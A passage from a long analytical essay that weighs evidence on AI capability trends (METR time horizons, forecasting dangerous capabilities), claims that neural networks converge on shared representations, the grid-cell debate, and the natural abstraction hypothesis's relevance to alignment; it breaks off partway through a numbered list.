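The domains are less independent than their subjects suggest. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated human times for several benchmarks from his own experience. He timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, and for programming problems he relied on his memory of preparing for job interviews. More importantly, much of the data comes from the same general-purpose models. A better model can raise scores in mathematics, science and programming at once, so the three trends don't independently confirm one growth rate. Self-driving is the clearest exception because it used a separate system.

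### What newer measurements changed

The growth rate for software depends on which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, that change raises the growth factor from about 21 to about 48. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls natural without rigid criteria for choosing tasks. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. An earlier critic complained in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving.

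One recent reanalysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons, while another makes the trend harder to interpret. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady doubling time can therefore hide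 changes in the pace of progress.

METR's latest update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

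The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in both areas, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. This plausibly explains the shared growth. If this explanation is right, growth should be slower where answers are hard to check.

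Internal company data also shows how much AI agents' performance varies between tasks that outsiders might group together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeed at 79% of training-run monitoring jobs and 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

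Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give time horizons, at an 80% success rate, 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data shows and 41 times as long as Google's. Those multiples are rough, because he had to infer the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, and some of the requests that employees make may be impossible. But METR's own work would lead us to expect a large gap. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

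### Forecasting a dangerous capability

Suppose a government wants to know when a model could complete, half the time, a dangerous project that would take a skilled person 1,000 hours. The answer depends heavily on which domain the project resembles:

| Assumption about the dangerous domain | Time until a 1,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Starts at 27 hours, doubles every 3.6 months | about 19 months |
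| Starts 50 times lower, doubles every 3.6 months | about 39 months |
| Starts at 27 hours, doubles every 20 months | almost 9 years |

The agreement between science, mathematics and programming is evidence for continued fast progress on other tasks that a computer can check, especially if companies train models on them. These tasks include some kinds of hacking, because a computer can check whether a program broke into a system. The agreement is much weaker evidence for fast progress in laboratory biology, where experiments are slow and a model's mistakes may not show up for weeks.

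METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but its 2025 comparison had no benchmark devoted to dangerous capabilities. METR listed two such benchmarks as future work, one on exploiting software flaws and one on laboratory protocols. Testing models released a year apart on these would let the government measure capability in the domains it cares about and estimate roughly how fast it is growing, which another mathematics benchmark could not do.

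## Apply the checks to the claim that neural networks converge on one representation

Two networks with the same loss can still work quite differently inside. The claim of convergent representations is that capable networks mostly represent things in similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. Unlike the claim that organisms, firms and programs all seek power, this one comes with measurements. The difficulty has been working out what similarity score two networks would get if they had nothing in common.

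### How to compare two networks

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a vector, which researchers treat as a point in space. Comparing two networks' vectors number by number would be pointless. Ramidi and Scharp explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that even running the same training method twice on the same data gives "cat" a different vector each time, because each run starts from random numbers. The relationships between "cat" and other words stay the same, however.

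Researchers therefore feed both networks the same inputs and check whether the networks place the same items close together. If one network takes pictures and the other takes text, the researchers give the first a picture and the second its caption.

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is the simpler of the two main measures. For each item, researchers list the k closest items in one network and the k closest in the other:

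overlap = average over all items of (number of items on both lists) / k

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, also depends on how far apart the items are. Researchers first subtract each network's average vector from all its vectors. For every pair of items i and j, they then multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. This gives a table K for one network and a table L for the other. The linear version of CKA is

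CKA = sum of K(i,j) × L(i,j) / √(sum of K(i,j)² × sum of L(i,j)²)

where each sum covers the whole table, including the entries that pair an item with itself. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose two networks place six pictures along a line. The first puts two animals at 0 and 1, two vehicles at 10 and 11, and two fruits at 20 and 21. The second swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruits. With k = 1, the overlap is a perfect 1 because every picture keeps its nearest neighbor, but the CKA is only 0.25.

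### From curve detectors to Plato

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, who were studying the inner workings of image networks, proposed that different networks learn analogous features, such as curve detectors, and connect them into analogous circuits. They called this claim universality. They had found a few such features in several networks and described the claim as speculative.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT went further in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the hypothesis in two parts. The first is the trend that bigger and better networks have more similar representations, even across pictures and text. The second explains the trend by proposing that the networks are all approximating one underlying reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal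 forms.

The trend could be real even if the explanation is wrong, so it makes sense to check the trend first.

### Why unrelated networks can look alike

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger networks would seem more alike even if they had learned nothing in common. Brbić says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the team began by asking why a measure should show any similarity between two random models that have never seen data.

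The first reason is width, and a simplified calculation shows how it works. Suppose each network assigns n items random vectors of d numbers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each table, an item's entry with itself is about d. Its entry with any other item is typically about √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. When researchers multiply the two tables together, the entries for different items mostly cancel out. But the n entries that pair an item with itself are large and positive in both tables, so they contribute n × d². The sum of squares for each table is about n × d² + n² × d. This gives

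CKA by chance ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 1,024 items, the chance score is about 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.50 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real vectors aren't this random, so the exact figures will differ, but wider networks still get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated.

Neighbor overlap mostly avoids this problem. If the networks are unrelated, each of the ten neighbors on one list has a 10/1,023 chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is about 1% at any width.

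The second reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. The real difference is smaller because neighboring layers resemble each other, but the look-elsewhere effect remains. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the two problems compound.

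### A baseline from shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They leave all the vectors as they are but pair each picture with a random caption, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a sentence about a bridge. This destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width and depth of the networks unchanged. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calculate

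calibrated score = (actual score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score below the threshold counts as zero.

Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of large ones scores 0.82 against a threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.10, so calibration removes the apparent convergence.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data. The raw scores of unrelated networks rose with width and depth, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. When the researchers added a real shared signal, the method detected it. Correcting each pair of layers separately failed because choosing the best pair afterward inflated the corrected scores.

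They then repeated the MIT team's test on 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They compared 204 pairs of networks, each with one image network and one language model, and measured how closely similarity tracked the language model's capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
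| Neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of points remain after someone rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible.

The correlation of 0.45 comes from pairs that include only 12 language models. With 12 unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in seven. The result for neighbor overlap would occur by chance much less often. The networks agreed on which items were neighbors but not on how far apart those neighbors were. Video networks gave similar results, although the smaller ones showed little of the trend.

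### A refinement, not a refutation

Gröger and colleagues propose that networks converge on which inputs they place near each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refutes it. If two networks have the same overall geometry, each input must also have the same neighbors in both, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse. According to EPFL, the MIT researchers responded constructively.

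This is logically correct, but it is a bigger concession than it sounds. Agreement on neighbors supports both hypotheses, and the calibration removed most of the evidence that favored the stronger one. That evidence was already thin. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that the MIT paper itself reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

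Bangachev and colleagues, however, doubt the explanation based on width, because trained networks are far from random. They argue that extra dimensions could make networks really more alike by giving them room to store features with less interference. This is a fair objection to calculations with random vectors, including the one above, but it is less of a problem for the shuffling method, which uses the networks' real vectors. If width produced a real correspondence between pictures and captions, shuffling would destroy it, and the actual score would exceed the threshold.

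The surviving agreement is also modest. Huh and colleagues reported overlaps of up to about 0.16, which is roughly 16 times the chance level but means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbors match. They left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

### Structure without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Aristotelian version is wrong about what separates the structure that converges from the structure that doesn't. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The paper adds a measure that is meant to be global but ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items in each network, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many of the 1,023 links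 in one network's tree also appear in the other's.

The trees agreed more than chance would predict in all 204 pairs, and agreement generally grew with capability. You et al. conclude that structure converges locally and globally.

I'm not convinced that the tree is a global measure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are local. The tree scores also put the 204 pairs in almost the same order as neighbor overlap does, with a correlation of 0.968, which I would expect if both measured nearly the same thing.

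Their result about distances is more informative. After rescaling each network's distances, they gave every shared link a weight that shrinks as the networks disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|ln(length in one network / length in the other)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, local agreement kept about 86%, 39% and 6% of its original strength. This suggests that the lengths of shared links typically differ by roughly 10 to 20%. A difference that small doesn't show much agreement, because distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway. The trend with capability also flattened as the test became stricter, which is better evidence that distances aren't converging.

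Bangachev and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because every network records which attributes an object has, such as being alive, furry or made of metal, but networks weight those attributes differently. A dog and a wolf share so many attributes that they would be close in any good network, but the exact distance between them would depend on the weights. Their account also includes noise from limited data, which fits their finding that language models agree more about common words. They found that the noise shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the noise.

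### Which differences to ignore

Networks never match exactly, so anyone who says that they converge has to ignore some differences. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its defenders say which ones. The options range from very strict to almost empty:

| Changes ignored | A measure that ignores them | What "convergence" then means |
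|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Procrustes distance | All distances match |
| The same, plus overall size | Linear CKA | The shapes match |
| Anything that preserves each item's nearest neighbors | Neighbor overlap | The neighbors match |
| Any reversible linear change | Canonical correlation analysis | Very little, if the networks are wide |

The bottom row's standard can become meaningless when a network's width is at least the number of items. A linear change can then usually move the items anywhere, so almost any two such networks would count as identical. Networks with different widths and training goals generally can't meet the top row's standard. Yao and colleagues add that a result applies only to the inputs researchers tested, since networks that agree on Wikipedia pictures might disagree on X-rays.

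The choice of measure makes the hypothesis flexible, because a defender can switch from matching shapes to matching neighbors after seeing the results. The Aristotelian hypothesis arose this way, from the measures that still showed convergence. The video networks and the different measure used by You's team are therefore more useful than further analyses of the original test, although You's team used the same 204 pairs.

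The hypothesis does well on the first check because it allows predictions from one field to another. If words and pictures really have the same neighbors, it should be possible to match pictures to words without ever seeing a correct pair, by lining up the two sets of relationships. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Schnaus and colleagues that did this. Ten categories can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, and the method got up to 100% right, though some attempts did worse. A more scalable version classified 51% of the pictures in a standard ten-category test correctly, compared with 10% by guessing.

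### Brains and the slice of the world they share with networks

Some evidence for convergence comes from brains. In one experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe, researchers recorded the brain activity of people and monkeys looking at the same 92 pictures and found that the two species' brains grouped the pictures in similar ways. Language models also partly match human brain activity, but the agreement can be slight. In a study of people listening to stories, the average correlation between a model's word similarities and the brain's was less than 0.1.

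*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many networks resemble human brains but rejects the Platonic explanation. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that an organism can sense and cares about. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, because ultraviolet patterns on flowers lead them to food. On this view, two systems develop similar representations where their senses, goals and surroundings overlap, and different ones elsewhere.

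Today's networks have a lot in common with us because they learn from photographs that people chose to take, of places where people live, and often from categories that people named. Under the Platonic hypothesis, the remaining differences are errors that better networks will correct. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic. For example, most standard image networks recognize objects by texture, while people rely on shape. Better performance also does not always make a network more like a brain.

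The Umwelt hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact, because its list of relevant constraints includes sensors, bodies, goals, energy supply and training data. A defender can attribute any agreement between two systems to a constraint they share, and any disagreement to one they don't. The Platonic hypothesis is similarly flexible, since a defender can say that any network that disagrees isn't capable enough yet. To test either hypothesis, researchers would have to predict which systems will agree before measuring them.

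The measurements are flexible too. A common method predicts each brain signal from a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units, with the weights chosen to fit that signal. With thousands of weights, very different networks can match the same brain about equally well.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells provide the most detailed example of how a resemblance to the brain can mislead. These neurons help animals keep track of where they are, and each one fires when the animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice across the floor. From 2018 onward, several teams trained networks on path integration, which means tracking position by adding up movements, and found units with similar patterns. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical theory that connects these trained networks to older models that researchers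 had wired by hand.

If the task alone produced the lattice, anyone who knew the task could have predicted a pattern in the brain. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) suggested that grid cells are universal across a wide variety of tasks. But it also reported that square grids replaced hexagonal ones when networks learned too fast, and that grids appeared only if the network had to output its position in certain formats.

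For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how much such choices matter. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimeters in an arena 2.2 meters wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers concentrated on settings that had worked before and counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the test.

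Whether grids appeared depended on the format of the network's output. Networks that reported their position as coordinates developed no grids, and neither did networks whose output units each responded to one place with a simple bump of activity. Grids appeared when each bump had a ring of inhibition of a particular shape around it. The published papers' description of that shape did not match the code. Real place cells, which these output units represent, have no such ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units more realistic variety, the networks still tracked their position but the grids disappeared.

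The designers also determined the details of the networks' grids. In the brain, grid cells come in groups, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next. Almost every trained network had only one spacing, which depended on how wide the designers had made the bumps.

Sorscher's team replied the same year with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, makes their case most fully. It uses the mathematics of pattern formation to explain when grids should appear. Two of the main conditions are firing rates that can't be negative and a center-surround structure, which would explain why networks without these features have no grids. The paper also reports that trained networks fit recordings from real neurons better than hand-designed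 models do.

Schaeffer's team was not persuaded, since most of the networks they had trained did not develop grids even in settings where the theory allows them. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they argue that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) concludes that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin.

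Sorscher's team is right that a theory of when grids appear is better than a general claim that they do. But even if that theory is correct, the output format now provides much of the explanation, and the people who chose the format already knew what grid cells look like. If researchers adjust a network until it produces a grid, a grid is likely whether or not the brain's cells arise in the same way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The good fit to neural recordings may not add much evidence either. Schaeffer and colleagues found signs that networks with more varied activity score higher simply because they give the fitting method more patterns to combine.

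The older hand-wired models, which Fiete helped develop, are better supported. They predicted that grid cells would keep the same relationships to one another in new surroundings and during sleep, and later experiments confirmed this.

### How much shared human data could explain

For the networks in the Platonic test, the designers' choices matter less than the data. The 204 pairs come from 12 language models in three families and 17 image networks in five. One language family, OpenLLaMA, is an open reproduction of another, LLaMA. Two image families are versions of CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, so some agreement with text is built into them. Another family learned from pictures that people had sorted into named categories. Only the remaining two, MAE and DINOv2, learned from pictures without captions or category names.

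The image networks' agreement with language models is the best evidence in the test, but even those networks learned from pictures that people selected. People often photograph dogs next to a person, a ball or a leash, and they mention the same things when they write about dogs. An image network and a language model could therefore both place dogs near balls in their representations because people connect the two, and not because the world divides up that way. The finding that language models agree more about common words doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a common word gives a model both more evidence about the world and more exposure to human habits.

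A third possibility is that similar designs produce similar representations. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a pile of loose particles. The predictors all had the same design and goal, but each received its input through a different image network. The overlap between predictors' representations often rose during training, and the researchers checked that this didn't just reflect similarity already present in the image networks. Overlap stayed low for the predictor that used ResNet, an older type of image network and the only one in the study that wasn't a transformer.

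Li and colleagues conclude that a shared goal can make networks' representations more similar, and that design limits how similar they become. But ResNet also did much worse on some of the tasks. On the object-pushing task, it succeeded 26% of the time, while each of the other networks succeeded at least 68% of the time. Its representation could therefore differ from theirs partly because it was less capable, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict.

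Landau and Keren raise a different problem, which more data of the same kind can't solve. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a network is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in bad light. The pattern could represent dogs, in which case the network is wrong about the horse, or it could represent both dogs and dimly lit horses. Even complete agreement with other networks wouldn't settle which, because they could all be making the same mistake. Landau and Keren think researchers need to find out how a network uses the pattern to succeed at a task.

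### An experiment with a robot and two sensors

An experiment that separates these explanations would have to remove human choices and shared designs while keeping the world the same. Bosch and colleagues suggest trying unfamiliar designs and senses such as smell and echolocation. For example, researchers could send a robot along random paths through forests, streets and farmland to record a picture and a sonar echo at every stop. They would train a transformer on the pictures and a very different kind of network on the echoes, without labels or captions, and repeat this with networks of several sizes. They would then compare the neighbor overlap with a shuffled baseline. Because nearby stops resemble each other, the researchers would have to shuffle whole stretches of the path instead of single stops.

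The overlap should still grow as the networks improve if the structure of the world causes convergence, but stay near the baseline if human choices or similar designs cause it. A low overlap would be harder to interpret, because sonar may miss most of what a camera picks up. The researchers could check for this by testing whether each network can predict features of the scene that both sensors should detect, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

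Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that the structure of the world is the main cause, a 40% chance that human data is, and a 20% chance that similar designs are. She puts the chance that the overlap will grow at 80% if the main cause is the world's structure, 15% if it is human data, and 10% if it is similar designs. Her probability that the world's structure is the main cause should then rise from 40% to 80% if the overlap grows, and fall to about 13% if it doesn't.

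## Judge what natural abstractions would mean for alignment

Even if the robot experiment worked, and the networks trained on pictures and echoes placed the same stops close together, that alone wouldn't make any AI system safe. For convergence to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, the shared structure must also include the things people care about, and a system that has those concepts must act on them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has developed the idea of shared concepts in the most detail, as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

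### Three claims in one hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds the information that matters far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

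A gear contains a huge number of jiggling atoms, but the gear's angle of rotation summarizes everything about it that affects the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth thinks such summaries are common because chaos wipes out most details. For example, if balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball is, but the number of balls and their total energy stay the same.

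Each claim needs its own evidence. In an early follow-up, Wentworth simulated a random network of variables and compared distant regions of 110 variables each. The information two regions shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, which supports abstractability. According to a summary posted under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the simulation couldn't test human compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

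The hypothesis matters for alignment because people want things like healthy children and clean rivers, not particular arrangements of atoms. If an AI system already has the same concepts, a developer could in principle use them to specify what she wants.

### What the translation theorem proves

A latent is a quantity that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

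mediation: P(X₁ and X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation is conditional independence again, with the latent in place of the theory. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after learning X₁, so redundancy means either part alone reveals the latent. Real cases meet these conditions only approximately.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Suppose someone takes one cubic millimeter of air from each end of a sealed box at thermal equilibrium. Each sample contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so if she knew how fast the molecules in one sample were moving, she could calculate the temperature of the whole box to within about two millionths of a degree. Temperature therefore satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because once she knows the temperature, the motions in one sample give her practically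 no further information about the motions in the other.

Most other quantities fail one of the conditions. A full list of the motions in the left sample passes mediation, but nobody could recover it from the right sample. You can easily tell from either sample whether the box is warmer than 20°C, but that fact doesn't account for the whole connection between them. Someone who knew only that the box was above 20°C could still learn that the right sample was at 35°C by measuring the left one.

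The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may think about the world in very different ways. It assumes that they divide the relevant part of the world into the same X₁ and X₂, agree on the probability of every combination of results, and each use a latent that fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

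The proof is short. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is information that they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection between them. If his latent must determine Alice's in every case, hers must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

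The result still holds approximately when the two conditions are only approximately met. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always reveals which side she noted, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side she noted.

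*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that the theorem's guarantee can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ only slightly. Suppose there are two recordings, each of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that one is a copy of the other, but allows a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated. Bob assigns the opposite probabilities. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, yet Alice has a natural latent of a million bits and Bob has nothing to summarize. Looking at the recordings would settle this particular disagreement, but humans and AI systems will never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem can't guarantee that their concepts will match.

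### A theory ahead of its tests

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's program in 2023, and some of their objections also apply to the later theorem. One is that information theory ignores how hard things are to compute. For example, some functions scramble a number in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the scrambled number still determines the original. Similarly, Bob's concepts might determine Alice's without anyone being able to do the translation. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it.

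They also objected that the results depend on how someone divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room, so you can tell the side from the position of either one. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles, but you can't tell the side from the gap. Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division, because causes act locally. Jenner wasn't convinced, since physicists use midpoints all the time.

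Their broader complaint was that Wentworth had called the hypothesis an empirical claim and announced a project to test it, but nearly two years later there had been no major experiment. He answered that he had run some simple checks on small image networks, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a case that would satisfy academics. According to *The Plan*, a 2025 update, work in his program then focused on natural latents for most of 2023 and 2024. That work produced a theorem, but as with Shannon's theorems, the proof is not evidence that actual minds meet its assumptions.

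Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence for convergence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain concepts that people recognize, and different networks have similar representations. The point about babies is a good one, because ten yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 1,024 possible meanings, so a child must start with a short list of candidates. But fast learning would be just as likely if that list came from the brain that all children share instead of from the world. The networks mostly learned from human data, and after calibration the best evidence for their similarity is that the same items tend to be close together in different networks' representations.

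### What would count against it

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post, asks what it would look like for the natural abstraction hypothesis to fail. Two systems with the same goals could explore the same world, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, and only the first would develop a concept of blue. Defenders of the hypothesis would probably not count this against it, since the cameras explain the difference. They could excuse other failures by pointing to differences in surroundings, amount of memory or goals.

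The post illustrates the point about goals with a game on a grid of 36 pixels. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have too little memory to treat every pixel separately, one will probably learn the concept "top half" and the other "outer rim", although they see the same grid. If defenders also make an exception for systems with different goals, their claim is only that similar systems in similar circumstances learn similar concepts, which hardly anyone would deny.

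Wentworth replied by rejecting some of these excuses. He agreed that the systems need mostly the same environment, but he thinks that different senses only make convergence harder and that more capable systems will overcome the difference. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, but they developed concepts of both as their science improved. He also said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals and constraints fail to converge, provided that the systems need and actually achieve fairly general abilities, which the pixel players don't.

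He also claims that natural abstractions form a discrete set. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but he thinks that if two people both have one, their intuitive concepts can't be only slightly different. A continuous range of concepts would contradict this claim.

The weak point is the term "general abilities". Until someone sets a standard for it, a defender can blame any disagreement on a system that isn't capable enough, as with the Platonic hypothesis. Researchers could choose a hundred varied tasks in advance, train systems with very different goals, and compare the concepts of the systems that pass.

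Some evidence from people counts against the strongest version. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2021 post, one commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island as they sail and track its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it doesn't always exist. Modern sailors, who use maps, find this system very hard to follow, and the traditional navigators have the same trouble with maps. Both groups have human brains and sail between islands, so their tools and training must have made much of the difference.

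Another commenter there separated the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that each subject has only one natural set. The navigators are evidence against a single set. They fit well with the idea that a subject has several good sets and that people can learn each other's sets with effort. If so, a developer would have to find out which set an AI system uses.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

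*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, defends the weaker claim that minds reach the same concepts when they face similar pressures and learn from similar data, and may form different ones when the pressures or data differ. For example, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim efficiently, although their ancestors looked very different. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, look very different.

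The post's main example is image classifiers, which usually label ordinary photographs as people would. But adding a barely visible pattern to a picture of an apple can make a classifier label it a toaster with high confidence.

A simplified calculation shows how a network can pass many ordinary tests and still fail this one. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small color picture by a weight, adds up the results, and calls the picture a toaster if the total is high enough. The weights are all the same size, but some are positive and some negative. If someone nudges every number up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel. Matching each nudge to the sign of its weight makes all the effects add up, so the total change is typically √150,528, or about 388, times as large. Ordinary photographs almost never contain a pattern that fits the weights so well, so testing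 on more of them wouldn't reveal the problem.

Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers about the same picture at several resolutions. To fool these networks, an attacker had to make changes that people could understand. In one example, a cloud that the network mistook for a mountain had gained a dark outline, and its white areas looked like snow. So networks could learn the more humanlike concept from ordinary photographs, but standard networks hadn't. This fits the weaker hypothesis, because learning the concept depended on a detail of the design. Wentworth could reply that a better learner moved closer to the human concept, as he would expect.

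One commenter asked how a concept that reflects the world differs from one that every learner under the same pressures adopts. If the pressures are universal, such as the need to predict well with limited time and memory, there may be no practical difference. But many pressures aren't universal, including human captions, particular rewards and consistency across resolutions. Researchers can vary these while keeping the world the same to test whether a concept reflects the world or the shared pressures.

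Another commenter argued that natural clusters require a natural way to measure similarity. Colors that are close together in one standard coding system can be far apart in another. A supporter of natural abstractions replied that definitions based on information don't use distances. That is true of natural latents, but the example of the two particles shows that they still depend on how someone divides the world into parts.

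A critic of all these convergence claims argued in 2026 that models are converging on the world as humans measure it. Cameras record the wavelengths people can see, and microphones record the frequencies people can hear. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to find a particle that their theory already predicted. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data would cover more of the world that people can measure, but the data would still not be a neutral sample of reality.

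The shared concepts may still be correct, since measurements with human instruments have overturned plenty of human ideas, including the ether. But if models share our concepts because developers train them on human data, a safety argument can't rely on them continuing to do so when developers train them on something else, such as simulated worlds or the results of the models' own experiments.

### From shared concepts to shared values

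Getting from convergence to a safe AI system takes four steps:

1. The system has human concepts of objects, such as trees and people.
2. It has a human concept of goodness.
3. That concept guides what it does.
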